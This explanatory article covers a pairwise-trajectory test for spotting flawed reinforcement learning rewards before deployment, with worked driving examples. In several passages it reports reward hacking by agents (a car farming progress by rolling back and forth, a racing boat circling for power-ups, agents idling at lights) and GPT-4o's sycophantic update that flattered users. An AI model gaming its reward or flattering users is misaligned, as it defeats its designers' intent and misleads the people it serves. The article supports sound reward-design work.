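# Checking a reward function before deployment by comparing pairs of trajectories

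## How a reward function ranks whole courses of behaviour

Reinforcement learning trains an AI agent by reward. A reward function gives a number after each step the agent takes, and a learning algorithm adjusts the agent's behaviour to increase the total. The reward function is written by hand or fitted to data, and it is easy to get wrong. One simple way to catch a mistake before the agent is deployed is to take two courses of behaviour that people rank without dispute, such as a drive that ends in a crash and a car left parked, and see whether the reward function ranks them the same way. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) sets out the check in this form. The check works because adding up the rewards for single steps ranks every course of behaviour open to the agent, including those the designer never thought about.

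### From steps to totals

Suppose a car has to cover a route of ten steps. At each step, the car is in a *state* (its position, its speed, what is around it) and takes an *action*, such as driving on or staying put. The action leads to a new state, and the reward function gives that step a number, the *reward*. The designer awards +1 for each step of progress, −1 for a crash, which ends the run, and 0 for standing still. In the lecture slides *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox adds up the rewards for two drives under this scheme. A car that advances four steps and crashes on the fifth collects 4 − 1 = 3. A car that never leaves its parking space collects 0. A car that completes the ten-step route safely collects 10.

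Each of these runs is a *trajectory*, the full sequence of states and actions in one run of the task. The sum of the rewards along a trajectory is its *return*, written G:

G = r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ

The rule that assigns G to whole trajectories is the *utility function*, a term Knox and colleagues borrow from decision theory. They prefer to reason about utility functions because they find the consequences of a rule for whole trajectories easier to see than those of a rule for steps. In the car example, the designer's three numbers each look sensible alone, since they reward progress, penalize a crash, and do neither for standing still, but their totals rank the trajectory with the crash above the one where the car stays parked.

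The agent's rule for choosing actions is its *policy*, written π. One policy can produce many trajectories, since traffic differs from one run to the next and the policy may itself involve chance. Reinforcement learning therefore judges a policy by its *expected return*, J(π), which is the average of G over the trajectories the policy produces, weighted by their probabilities. If the crash penalty in the example is raised from 1 to 54, the returns become 10 for arriving, 0 for staying parked and −50 for crashing. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) use the same figures to illustrate the point in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*. The parked car now ranks above the crash, as it should. But a policy that arrives safely nine times in ten and crashes the tenth time has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 4, so the reward function still ranks it above staying parked,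 which returns 0. Knox marks this as a mismatch with the human ranking.

A chance mixture of trajectories like this one is called a *lottery*. Muslimani and colleagues state the general rule that a reward function ranks trajectories with the same starting point by their returns, and lotteries over them by their expected returns. This ranking follows from adding up rewards, whether or not anyone intends it or looks at it.

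The sum can also include a *discount factor*, γ, between 0 and 1, which shrinks rewards more the later they come, so that G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … Even a factor close to 1 can have a large effect. Driving agents often work in steps of a tenth of a second, and Knox calculates that at γ = 0.99 a reward 22.9 seconds away keeps only a tenth of its value. After a minute, it keeps about a quarter of one per cent. A crash penalty of 54 a minute away would then count for about 0.13, less than a single step of progress now, so the choice of discount factor can change which trajectory ranks higher. Researchers often discount because it makes learning more stable. Knox recommends leaving the discount out of the definition of any task that has a natural end, as a drive does, and Knox and colleagues compare drives by their undiscounted sums.

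Every reward function gives a ranking, but a ranking that a person holds can come from a reward function only under certain conditions. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) works out these conditions, starting from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem about preferences among lotteries. The theorem requires that a person can compare any two lotteries, that the preferences are not circular, and that mixing the same third outcome into both sides of a comparison does not change which side is preferred. It also requires that, for any good, middling and bad outcome, the person values some gamble between the good and the bad exactly as much as the middling one. Preferences that meet all four conditions match the expected value of some utility function. Splitting that utility into rewards that each depend on a single step requires a fifth condition, on how much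 a preference between two futures may shrink when the same step comes before both.

People can break these conditions without being foolish. For example, someone breaks the fourth if they think that any chance of a crash, however small, is enough reason not to leave the parking space. No finite crash penalty will reproduce that view.

### Thinking in steps, learning from totals

Designers tend to judge each step separately. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports that most of the experts observed writing rewards judged how good each single situation was, although the algorithm would maximise the sum. Suppose the car's designer gives 0 for a step backwards because reversing seems harmless. A car that rolls back one step and forward again gains 1, and it can repeat this until the run ends. Doing so 200 times earns 200, while driving straight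 to the destination earns 10. Knox makes the same point with an agent on a grid that earns 1 for each move towards a goal and so has no reason ever to reach it. Giving the car −1 for each step back removes the gain, but the designer has to think of this back-and-forth movement first, and the list of single-step rewards doesn't show it.

*Reward shaping* is extra reward, such as a bonus for keeping to the middle of the lane, that guides learning but does not measure the desired outcome. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999) that the best policy stays the same if the extra reward is the change in some fixed function of the state from one step to the next. They also proved that any other kind of extra reward may make a worse policy rank highest.

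*Reward hacking* is behaviour, such as the shuffling car's, that earns high reward while defeating the designer's purpose. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a boat in a racing game that spins in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the track.

### Training an agent and watching it

The usual way to find out what a reward function favours is to train on it. The designer picks a learning algorithm, trains a policy and watches what it does. If the behaviour looks wrong, the designer adjusts the reward and trains again. In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) call this way of judging a reward the "rollout method". A rollout is one run of the trained policy. All eight groups of driving researchers who described their design process to Knox and colleagues had used this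 kind of trial and error. So had 92 per cent of the 24 practitioners surveyed by Booth and colleagues.

Language models now do much of the work in iterative reward design. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) shows one round of Eureka, a system of this kind, on a simulated robot that has to press a button. A language model wrote eight reward functions, and the system trained a policy on each for a million steps. The best policy succeeded 89 per cent of the time, and the worst never succeeded. Eureka kept the best reward function and had the language model revise it for the next round.

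Each revision of a reward function requires another training run, which takes a lot of computation. *CARLA* (2017), which presents a driving simulator, trained its agent for 10 million steps, equivalent to about 12 days of non-stop driving at 10 frames a second. The paper stopped there because of the computation required, although it notes that hundreds of millions of steps were common in the field. Searching for a good reward function means repeating training many times. One search in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* took 40 policy trainings at full budget.

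The reward function and the discount factor determine how trajectories are ranked, but a trained agent's behaviour also depends on how well the learning algorithm searched. Booth and colleagues trained agents with two standard algorithms on the same reward function, in a small grid world where an agent must quench its thirst before it can eat. They scored the agents by how much of the time they were fed. One algorithm averaged 232,055 and the other 107, and thirty further runs of each confirmed the difference, though it was smaller. A designer who had tried only the weaker algorithm would probably have rejected a workable reward function. Booth and colleagues then ranked 5,196 reward functions by the performance of the agents trained on them, once with a discount factor of 0.99 and once with 0.8. The two rankings were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.07 on a scale from −1 to 1. Both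 results come from a single toy task. The second also mixes two effects, unlike the first, because changing the discount factor changes which trajectories the reward function ranks highest.

Knox and colleagues also object in principle to designing a reward function by trial and error, because the reward function defines the problem, and a problem should not change to suit one candidate solution. They make two exceptions. A designer may tune shaping rewards by trial and error if these are kept separate from the true reward, and may revise the true reward if watching the agent has changed the designer's idea of good performance. The second exception is broad, because watching a trained agent can reveal behaviour that nobody had imagined, such as the shuffling car's.

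Good behaviour in training is only weak evidence that a reward function is right. Gleave and colleagues imagine a user who prefers A to B and B to C, and a reward function that ranks them A, C, B. The agent goes to A when it can, so the error shows only when A is out of reach and the agent goes to C instead of B. The first version of the car's reward has the same flaw, because it gives 10 for arriving, 3 for crashing and 0 for staying parked. On a clear road the trained car arrives every time, and an observer finds nothing to correct. On sheet ice, where every drive ends in a crash, setting off still earns more than staying parked.

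Some faults in a reward function show up only after an agent has acted on them, and even watching the agent may not reveal them. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, a simulated care robot that had learned to scratch a patient's itch scored well on the task's own reward, even though at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain. That force does not show on video. When two of the authors watched recordings from the same group of care tasks and rated whether the robot had done the job, their ratings correlated only weakly with the official scores (0.36).

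That robot existed in simulation, but a fault that gets past training in a product affects its users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, that went out on 25 April 2025 and made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and fuel their anger. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. According to the company's account, as quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, training had included a new reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that held flattery in check. OpenAI had released the update even though expert testers had raised concerns about the model's behaviour.

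### Looking at the reward function itself

A check that needs no training avoids most of this. Finding the return of a given trajectory takes only addition, which can be done by hand for a reward as simple as the car's. The result doesn't depend on which algorithm later does the learning, and the check can be done before any agent acts.

The difficulty is finding something to compare the answer with. Gleave and colleagues devised a method that needs no training, but it measures the distance between two reward functions, so it can show that one is wrong only if the other is correct. They acknowledge that a correct reward function is rarely available outside benchmarks. Asking people to score trajectories does not help much either, because, as Knox and colleagues point out, people find it hard to do so consistently with utility theory, though they can sometimes say quite easily which of two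 trajectories is better.

Their check uses only that easier judgement. Five researchers at Bosch, the University of Texas at Austin and Sony AI wrote the article, which appeared in 2021 and then in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 2023. It offers eight "sanity checks" for reward functions and applies them to 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving. One of the checks compares trajectories. If people agree that one trajectory is better than another, the reward function should give it the higher return. Knox has since called this "the most powerful method I'm aware of" for finding a reward function that departs from what people want. A system called CARD uses a version of this check in the automated loop, testing whether a candidate reward ranks successful trajectories above failed ones before using it for training.

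## How to test a reward function with a pair of trajectories

Knox and colleagues state the check as a rule for any two trajectories, A and B:

A is worse than B if and only if G(A) < G(B)

Here "worse" is a human judgement, and G is the return under the reward function. The judgement can come from one person or from a system that decides for many, such as regulation. Because the rule covers every pair, one clear counterexample is enough to show that the reward function is flawed. A tie can also be a counterexample. If people think A is worse than B but both return 10, the reward function gives an agent no reason to choose B.

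A counterexample does not measure how serious the flaw is, but a strong human preference for the trajectory with the lower reward suggests that it is serious. For example, ranking a crash above a parked car is a more serious error than misordering two acceptable ways of parking.

### From a pair to a verdict

The tester first picks a pair on which all stakeholders agree. Knox and colleagues compare a drive that goes well until the car crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. They presume that, in ordinary circumstances, any appropriate set of stakeholders would rather leave the car parked than send it to a certain collision. Without that agreement, a mismatch between the reward function's ranking and the tester's would prove little, because the tester's judgement could be wrong. The pair also has to suit the task. Jaritz and colleagues wrote one of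 the reward functions in Knox and colleagues' article for a racing video game, where real-world safety standards do not apply.

The tester then describes each trajectory using only the quantities the reward function depends on. A one-minute drive at ten steps a second contains 600 states and 600 actions, but if the reward depends only on the distance covered, the final speed and the damage, those three numbers are enough to compute the return.

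The tester has to assume some details. Knox and colleagues assume that the successful part of a drive incurs no unnecessary penalties and that each positive term takes its best value. When they cannot work out a route's length, they set it at 1 km. These favourable assumptions raise the return of the crashing drive as well as the safe one, which makes a reversal more likely, so it is worth repeating the calculation with a mediocre drive before the crash. Knox and colleagues list their assumptions so that readers can do this, and they expect that no verdict would change.

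A trajectory described only by its outcomes need not come from a recording. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, build pairs from scratch, much like "would you rather" questions. A tester could ask, for instance, whether a passenger would rather have a 20-minute trip for $10 or a 15-minute trip for $14. When the reward function is a weighted sum of such outcomes, the difference between two returns is

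G(A) − G(B) = w₁(x₁(A) − x₁(B)) + … + wₙ(xₙ(A) − xₙ(B))

where each x is an outcome and each w its weight. Whatever the two trajectories have in common drops out. Shi and Knox use this to find weights, where the pairwise test checks weights that already exist. Each answer rules out all the weights that would give the opposite ranking, and their method picks the next pair to cut the remaining possibilities roughly in half. The efficiency has a price. A mistaken answer discards the right weights for good, and because every new question divides only what remains, no later answer can contradict the mistake.

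### The CARLA reward, worked through

The reward function published with the CARLA driving simulator adds up five changes from one step to the next:

r = Δd + 0.05Δv − 0.00002Δc − 2Δs − 2Δo

Here d is the distance travelled along the route in metres, v is the speed in km/h, and c is the collision damage, which Knox and colleagues take to run from 0 to 1. The proportions of the car that overlap the sidewalk and the opposite lane are s and o. Knox and colleagues assume a 1 km route, a final speed of 60 km/h for both moving cars, and a crashing car that leaves its lane completely and suffers total damage. Since every term uses the change in a quantity, the changes over the run add up to that quantity's final value minus its starting value.

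| Term | Crash halfway | Parked | Safe arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 500 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Speed | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Damage | −0.00002 | 0 | 0 |
| Sidewalk | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Opposite lane | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| **Return** | **501** | **0** | **1,003** |

The reward function correctly ranks arrival first, but it ranks the crash 501 points above the parked car. At one point per metre, wrecking the car lowers the return by as much as losing 0.02 millimetres of progress. Under the same assumptions, a car that crashes after x metres returns x + 1, which is always more than the parked car's 0, so the crash ranks higher wherever along the route it happens.

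The scale of the damage figure is less certain. *CARLA* describes the signal as cumulative impact from collisions. It also suggests that its trained agent hit few pedestrians because such collisions brought a large negative reward, which is hard to reconcile with a maximum penalty of 0.00002. The penalty would be larger if the simulator reports impact on a larger scale, but the damage figure would have to exceed 25 million for the crash to rank below parking. A tester with access to the simulator can determine the scale by logging a few crashes.

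The article shows the reversal but doesn't calculate the penalty needed to correct it, which follows from the same arithmetic. If the designer adds a fixed penalty P for any crash, a crash halfway along a route of L metres returns L/2 + 1 − P, so P must exceed L/2 + 1 for the crash to score lower than parking. Longer routes therefore need larger penalties. The first three lengths below are the average distances of driving tasks in the larger of CARLA's two original towns, and the last column shows the result of a penalty of 250.

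| Route | Penalty must exceed | Return of a halfway crash if P = 250 |
|---|---|---|
| 200 m | 101 | −149 |
| 400 m | 201 | −49 |
| 770 m | 386 | 136 |
| 1 km | 501 | 251 |

The same reward function passes on the two shorter routes and fails on the two longer ones. The result also depends on where the car crashes. On the 400 m route, a trajectory that crashes just before the destination has a return of about 151 despite the penalty. A designer who wants one fixed penalty should therefore test it on the longest route the car will drive, with the crash at the end.

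Rewarding the share of the route completed, instead of metres, removes the dependence on length. Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) train a driving agent this way in *CaRL*. The whole route is worth 100 points, and a collision ends the run and subtracts 1 point. A car that crashes halfway gets 50 − 1 = 49 on a route of any length, if it has broken no other rules. A parked car gets 0, so the reward still wrongly ranks the crash above staying parked. Jaeger and colleagues deliberately keep the penalty small so that an agent that still crashes often early in training does not lose reward by setting off.

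They also argue that the best possible return goes to a car that completes the route without an infraction. That is true, but it doesn't rule out the reversal, which concerns two lower-ranked trajectories. Comparing the reward with the benchmark's own driving score would not expose the problem either. That score multiplies the share of the route completed by a factor that falls with each infraction, so the parked car again gets 0 and the car that crashed gets more than 0.

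### Finding pairs that expose a fault

Comparing a crash with staying idle is one example of a more general test, which compares doing nothing with an attempt that ends badly. For the simulated care robot that pressed too hard on a patient's arm, the test would compare staying still with scratching the patient's itch but injuring them.

Knox and colleagues offer eight sanity checks for unsafe reward shaping, mismatched preference orderings, undesired risk tolerance, learnable loopholes, missing attributes, redundant attributes, trial-and-error design and an incomplete description of the problem. A tester can do three of them by comparing trajectories. The check on preference orderings is the pairwise test itself, the check on risk tolerance compares a sure outcome with a gamble, and the search for loopholes becomes a comparison when the tester computes returns.

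The loophole check starts with a trajectory in which a trained agent showed unwanted behaviour. The tester edits the trajectory as little as possible to remove that behaviour, then computes the return of both versions. If the original has the higher return, the reward function probably contains a loophole. For the car that rolls back and forth to collect progress rewards, the edited version has the car drive straight to the destination. The return is 10 for the edited version and 200 for the original.

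A less obvious candidate comes from Jaeger and colleagues, who retrained an earlier driving agent called Roach. Roach's reward includes a term for matching a desired speed. At a red light the desired speed is zero, so a stationary car gets the full speed reward at every step. Some of the trained cars stayed put when the light turned green and waited for the next red. Lights in CARLA are red for a long time and green only briefly, so waiting still earned a large return. The edited trajectory is the same drive, except that the car moves off on green.

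If the edited drive has a lower return, the reward function is at fault. If it has a higher return, the reward function ranks this pair correctly, and the learning algorithm had not yet found the better behaviour. Jaeger and colleagues call the waiting a local minimum, a habit that small changes to the policy do not improve. Many of their training runs eventually escaped it, which suggests that the algorithm was responsible for at least part of the problem. After training, the agents still approached green lights more slowly than usual, presumably so that they would have to stop at the next red.

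Rewards for single steps towards a goal are also worth testing. For the agent on a grid that earns 1 for each move towards its goal, we can compare a direct trip to the goal with a long spell of pacing back and forth, which earns a higher return.

Knox also describes a variant that gives 0 for a move towards the goal and −1 for anything else. The direct trip now has a return of 0 and 100 moves of pacing have a return of −50, so this pair passes. But the task is to arrive as quickly as possible, and a pair with closer arrival times still fails. An agent that takes two steps in the wrong direction loses 2 points and arrives four moves late. If bumping into a wall leaves the agent where it was, an agent that does so three times loses 3 points and arrives three moves late, so the slower trip has the higher return. A reward of −1 for every move until the goal corrects both errors, because the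 return is then the negative of the number of moves.

Checks that do not compare trajectories can still suggest pairs to test. If a reward function leaves out passenger comfort, two drives that differ only in how hard the car brakes will receive the same reward. If it penalizes lane changes, the tester can compare a car that changes lanes to keep clear of an erratic driver with one that stays alongside. The penalty counts against the safer car, an objection Knox and colleagues raise to a lane-change penalty used in one of the papers they reviewed.

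### Whole runs and real endings

Both trajectories have to run from start to finish. If the tester cuts off the crashing drive just before the collision, what remains is good driving with a high return. People judging a fragment may also consider where it is heading, which the rewards inside the fragment do not include. This matters for systems that learn rewards from people's choices between short segments, because they often assume that people compare the summed rewards in each. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proves that learning on this assumption is not guaranteed to recover a reward function with the correct optimal policies. The guarantee fails, for example, when segments are a single step long, or in tasks where runs from the same state can differ in length.

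The rules for ending a run can determine which trajectory ranks higher. Suppose each step gives a reward of −1 and a crash adds −10. A car that arrives after 50 steps returns −50, and one that crashes on the fifth step returns −15. The crash ranks higher because it ends the run before more step penalties accumulate. The Farama Foundation forbids negative rewards in highway-env, its driving simulator, for this reason. But if rewards are never negative, a car that receives a positive reward at every step may increase its return by delaying its arrival.

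A time limit matters in the same way. Isele and colleagues designed a reward for crossing intersections that gives −0.01 per step, −10 for a collision and +1 for getting across. Knox and colleagues compute −10.1 for a car that crashes halfway and −1 for a car that waits out the 20-second limit, so the reward function correctly ranks waiting above crashing. But the waiting car loses 0.05 points a second, so without a time limit its total would match the crashed car's after 202 seconds and then fall below it, and the reward function would fail the test. Knox and colleagues suspect that most of the time limits in the papers they reviewed exist to make training feasible and are not part of the task. A tester should find out whether a limit is part of the task before using it in the comparison.

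Runs can also end under different rules in training and evaluation. In *CARLA*, a collision ends a training run but not a test run. Under the test rules, a car could crash, drive on and still reach its destination. With the damage scale that Knox and colleagues assume, its return would be 1,002.99998, compared with 1,003 for a clean drive. The clean drive ranks higher, so the pair passes, but the margin is far too small to affect any learning algorithm.

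Jaeger and colleagues had to change their reward for the nuPlan simulator, where every run lasts 15 seconds. A car that finished early could earn no more reward, so a collision afterwards did not lower its total. They added a small bonus for every moment without a major infraction. A parked car collects the bonus for the full 15 seconds, while a car that crashes loses the rest of it. Whether crashing still scores higher than parking depends on the size of the bonus.

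### The same starting point

Comparing the returns of two trajectories tests a reward function only if an agent could choose between them from the same starting point. Under the CARLA reward, a safe 100 m trip has a return of 103 and a crash halfway along a 1 km route has a return of 501, but this isn't a valid test because the routes differ and no agent has to choose between them.

Reward shaping gives a more exact reason to insist on a shared start. The safe kind of shaping adds the change in a function Φ of the state, called the potential, to each reward:

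r′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s is the state before the step, s′ the state after it and γ the discount factor. Over a run of T steps, from state s₀ to state s_T, the additions are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential in between appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and cancels. This is a telescoping sum. Muslimani and colleagues work with runs that never end and a discount factor below 1, where the term for the final state shrinks to nothing. What remains is

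G′ = G − Φ(s₀)

Potential-based shaping subtracts the potential of the starting state from a trajectory's return, so it cannot change the order of two trajectories that start in the same state. It can change the order when the starting states differ. For example, if trajectory A has a return of 5 from a state with potential 4, and trajectory B has a return of 3 from a state with potential 0, shaping changes the returns to 1 and 3 and reverses the ranking. Muslimani and colleagues prove that potential-based shaping is guaranteed to preserve the ranking of two trajectories, or of two lotteries over trajectories, if and only if they have the same distribution of starting states.

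In a run that does end, the potential of the final state stays in the sum. The usual remedy is to set it to zero at every ending. Otherwise a bad run can tie with a good one, as happens with the CARLA reward. Without discounting, that whole reward is the change in one quantity, d + 0.05v − 0.00002c − 2s − 2o, so the return depends only on the first and last states. A car loses 2 points when it drives onto the sidewalk and regains them when it drives off. A car that covers most of its kilometre on the sidewalk and rejoins the road before the destination therefore gets a return of 1,003, the same as a car that never left the road. People would rank the two very differently, so this tie is a second failure of the same reward function. Setting the potential to zero at every ending would not help, because the reward consists entirely of shaping, with no separate measure of good driving, and all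 runs from a given start would then tie.

### Discounting in the task and in the algorithm

Knox warns against confusing two discount factors that can apply to the same reward function. The task's discount factor defines the return, and therefore the ranking of trajectories being tested. The other is a setting of the learning algorithm. Researchers keep it at or below the task's factor, usually at 0.99 or less in work with deep neural networks.

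The test uses undiscounted returns, so it evaluates the task that the reward function defines. Nearly all the papers that Knox and colleagues reviewed used discounting during training, and an agent trained that way may effectively rank trajectories differently. With a discount factor of 0.99 and ten steps a second, for example, an event a minute away barely counts.

Suppose a designer repairs the CARLA reward with a crash penalty of 600. On the 1 km route, a drive that crashes halfway now has a return of −99, below the parked car's 0, so the reward function passes the test. However, the algorithm uses a discount factor of 0.99, and at a steady 60 km/h the crash comes after 30 seconds. Discounted to the start of the drive, the distance covered before the crash is worth about 158 points and the penalty only about 30. The drive that ends in a crash therefore scores higher than staying parked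 again, and the penalty would have to exceed 3,000 to change this. A discount factor of 0.999 would distort the comparison much less, because a reward would take 230 seconds to fall to a tenth of its value instead of 23.

The distortion is greatest when the car must decide early. A second before an avoidable collision, the penalty still has about nine tenths of its weight, so a car trained with the discount has good reason to brake. On sheet ice, where braking does not work, the decision that matters is whether to leave the parking space, and the penalty has almost no weight at that point.

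Discounting can also hide a gap in the reward function. The reward of Jaeger and colleagues gives 100 points for a completed route whether the drive takes two minutes or four, so the two drives tie in the pairwise test even though passengers would prefer the faster one. They left speed out because most learning algorithms discount, which makes points worth more when they come sooner. The racing reward of Jaritz and colleagues has the same gap. In its simplest version, the reward at each step is the car's speed, but a car at half the speed takes twice as many steps to finish the lap, so its return is the same. Knox and colleagues compute a return of 1,065,960 for a 9.87 km lap at about 73 km/h, and the speed cancels out of their sum. Over one lap, only the algorithm's discount factor gives the agent a reason to drive fast, and that reason weakens if someone later raises the factor to make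 the agent plan further ahead.

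## How to tell how serious a flaw is

The pairwise test gives only a pass or a fail. Knox and colleagues also treat the strength of people's preference as a sign of severity, but it is a rough guide. Neither helps much when a designer has to choose between two faulty rewards, or has one that passes but may still be dangerous.

The gap between the two returns depends on the units of the reward, so its size alone doesn't show how serious a flaw is. The CARLA reward scores a crash halfway along the route 501 points above a parked car. If the designer divides every weight by 1,000, the gap shrinks to 0.501 but the ranking of trajectories stays the same. Muslimani and colleagues prove more generally that multiplying all expected returns by a positive constant, or adding the same constant to all of them, changes no preference between trajectories or lotteries. Their Trajectory Alignment Coefficient,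 which scores agreement with a person over a set of pairs, measures how widespread the disagreement is, but it gives a misordered crash the same weight as a misordered parking manoeuvre.

### The indifference point

A ratio of two gaps does survive a change of units. Knox and colleagues get one by adding a third trajectory, a drive that arrives safely, and asking how likely success must be before a gamble between arriving and crashing is worth exactly as much as staying parked:

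G(idle) = p G(success) + (1 − p) G(crash)

Solving for p gives the indifference point:

p = [G(idle) − G(crash)] / [G(success) − G(crash)]

The returns used earlier were 10 for arriving, 0 for parking and −50 for crashing, so p is 50/60, or about 0.83. A policy that arrives nine times in ten exceeds p, so it ranked above staying parked.

Few people have a feeling for whether 0.83 is a safe number, so Knox and colleagues convert it to distance. At the indifference point, a car completes p/(1 − p) drives for every crash, and the drive that ends in the crash covers half the route:

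km per collision = (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × route length in km

The fraction p/(1 − p) also equals [G(idle) − G(crash)] / [G(success) − G(idle)]. Compared with staying put, this is the loss from a crash divided by the gain from an arrival. This form simplifies the later calculations.

The method works only if the reward function ranks the three trajectories in the right order. For the CARLA reward, p is about −1, which is not a valid probability, because the reward ranks driving above parking even if every drive ends in a crash. Outside driving, the sure option can be any safe default. Knox and colleagues give the example of a video game in which the player can finish the level at once or go for more points and risk running out of time.

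### Two published rewards

In *Navigating Occluded Intersections with Autonomous Vehicles using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Isele, Rahimi and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated car to cross intersections without traffic lights. Their reward function passes the pairwise test because it scores a crash halfway (−10.1) below waiting out the 20-second limit (−1). Knox and colleagues assume that a left turn of about 20 metres takes 4 seconds, which is 20 steps with a penalty of 0.01 each. With the 1 point for getting across, a safe crossing returns 0.8.

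p = (−1 + 10.1) / (0.8 + 10.1) = 0.835

The reward function therefore ranks going higher than waiting for any policy that crashes in fewer than about one in six attempts. The two options score equally when the policy crashes about once every 0.11 km, which is (5.06 + 0.5) × 0.02.

Knox and colleagues only diagnose the flaw, but we can also solve the same equation for the penalty that a given safety standard requires. Suppose the stakeholders accept at most one collision per 2,000 km, which is 100,000 crossings. Each safe crossing gains 1.8 points over waiting, so the penalty for a crash has to be about 100,000 × 1.8 = 180,000 points instead of 10.

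The result depends much more on the time limit than on how long the turn takes. The better of the two trained agents averaged 5.4 seconds for this turn, and using that figure instead of 4 only changes the result from 0.11 to 0.12 km. In a second set of experiments, Isele and colleagues allowed 60 seconds, so waiting returns −3. With everything else unchanged, p falls to 0.65 and the distance to 0.047 km.

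A designer can also move the indifference point by accident. Knox warns that adding a constant to the reward for every step is safe only if all trajectories from a given state have the same length. For example, if the car receives a bonus of 0.03 per step, it collects the bonus 100 times by waiting and 20 times by crossing. Waiting then returns 2 and crossing returns 1.4, so the best policy is never to cross.

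The second case, *LeTS-Drive* (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2019), has a much larger penalty. Its system steers a simulated car through crowds of pedestrians, and the reward function subtracts 1,000 × (v² + 0.5) for a collision, where v is the speed in metres per second. It also subtracts 0.1 for each time step and each change of speed. Knox and colleagues assume a 40-metre route and use the best system's averages of 29.6 seconds and 18.2 decelerations. The average speed is then 1.35 metres per second, about walking pace, and the collision penalty is 2,326. The smaller penalties over half a drive add another 16, so a drive that crashes halfway has a return of about −2,342.

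In their appendix, Knox and colleagues print this return as −515.71, the value their formula gives at a speed of zero. The misprint does not affect their result, because the indifference point they report, 0.9617, follows only from the correct value, −2,342.

| | Intersection reward | LeTS-Drive reward |
|---|---|---|
| Return of a halfway crash | −10.1 | −2,342 |
| Return of waiting | −1 | −120 |
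| Return of success | 0.8 | −31.42 |
| Indifference point p | 0.835 | 0.962 |
| Km per collision | 0.11 | 1.02 |

The LeTS-Drive penalty is more than 200 times as large as the other, but the distance per collision is only nine times as long, mostly because driving also gains far more over waiting in LeTS-Drive (89 points, compared with 1.8). The size of a penalty therefore means little unless we know how much the car gains by taking the risk.

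The same ratio is easier to judge in money. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing driving rewards in a currency, and note that the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. Under the LeTS-Drive reward, a collision at walking pace loses 25 times what a completed drive gains. If a completed drive is worth $5 to the passenger, the penalty for hitting a pedestrian at that speed is $125. Even if only one such collision in 10,000 were fatal, the deaths alone would cost an average of $1,160 per collision.

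### Tolerated risk and actual crashes

An indifference point does not predict how often a trained agent will crash. On the left turn analysed above, the two agents of Isele and colleagues crashed in 0.01 and 0.11 per cent of runs, although the reward function would still favour driving at a crash rate of 16 per cent. Cai and colleagues report collisions in 0.2 per cent of drives, against an indifference point of 3.8 per cent. Avoiding a crash still raises the return, so an agent that can drive both fast and safely earns more by doing so.

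The tolerance starts to matter when driving safely takes longer. In their second set of experiments, Isele and colleagues blocked the car's view of the road, doubled the traffic and stopped the other cars from slowing down. With obstructions 30 metres long, a hand-written rule that made the car creep forward until it could see had no collisions, but it averaged 28.6 seconds per crossing and ran out of time in 16 per cent of runs. A trained agent that could also creep forward took 11.7 seconds and crashed in 7.1 per cent of runs.

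If a crash happens after about as long as a crossing takes, these figures give an expected return of about −0.37 for the agent and −0.84 for the rule. The reward function therefore ranks a policy that crashes once in 14 runs above one that did not crash at all. Raising the crash penalty from 10 to 17 would reverse this ranking, but the reward function would still be far from meeting any standard for road use.

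The same trade can appear during training. *BXRL* (2026) describes an agent in a driving simulator called HighJax. Over the first four million steps, the agent learned to slow down and keep to the right-hand lane, and its survival rate rose from 0.04 to 0.85. Then it learned to speed up and crashed more often, but it gained more reward from the extra speed than it lost from the collisions.

### Whether people have an indifference point

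The calculation is exact for the reward function, apart from the assumptions about the trajectories, because reinforcement learning ranks policies by expected return. Comparing the result with what people want also requires that their preferences among gambles follow expected utility and that they agree on an acceptable level of risk.

The continuity axiom of von Neumann and Morgenstern guarantees that an indifference point exists, but people who refuse any chance of a crash violate the axiom. However, Knox and colleagues observe that drivers seem to weigh the risk, since they drive on most days but sometimes refuse to in severe weather. This suggests that even people who would deny having a threshold have one.

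A better-documented objection is that people give extra weight to certainty. In Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 paper on prospect theory, 80 per cent of participants preferred a sure 3,000 Israeli pounds to an 80 per cent chance of 4,000. With both probabilities divided by four, 65 per cent preferred a 20 per cent chance of 4,000 to a 25 per cent chance of 3,000. This switch is inconsistent with expected utility theory, in which scaling both probabilities down equally cannot change which option is better. The indifference calculation also has a sure option, the parked car, so people may demand more safety when comparing it with a gamble than when choosing between two risky ways of driving. A tester can check for this by also asking about two risky policies, such as a slow one and a fast one.

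Kahneman and Tversky argued that people tend to give small probabilities too much weight, and the probabilities that matter in driving are very small. Few people can judge intuitively how much worse a 1 in 100,000 risk is than a 1 in a million risk. Accident records are probably a better guide than interviews. Knox and colleagues use the crash rates of human drivers for their comparison.

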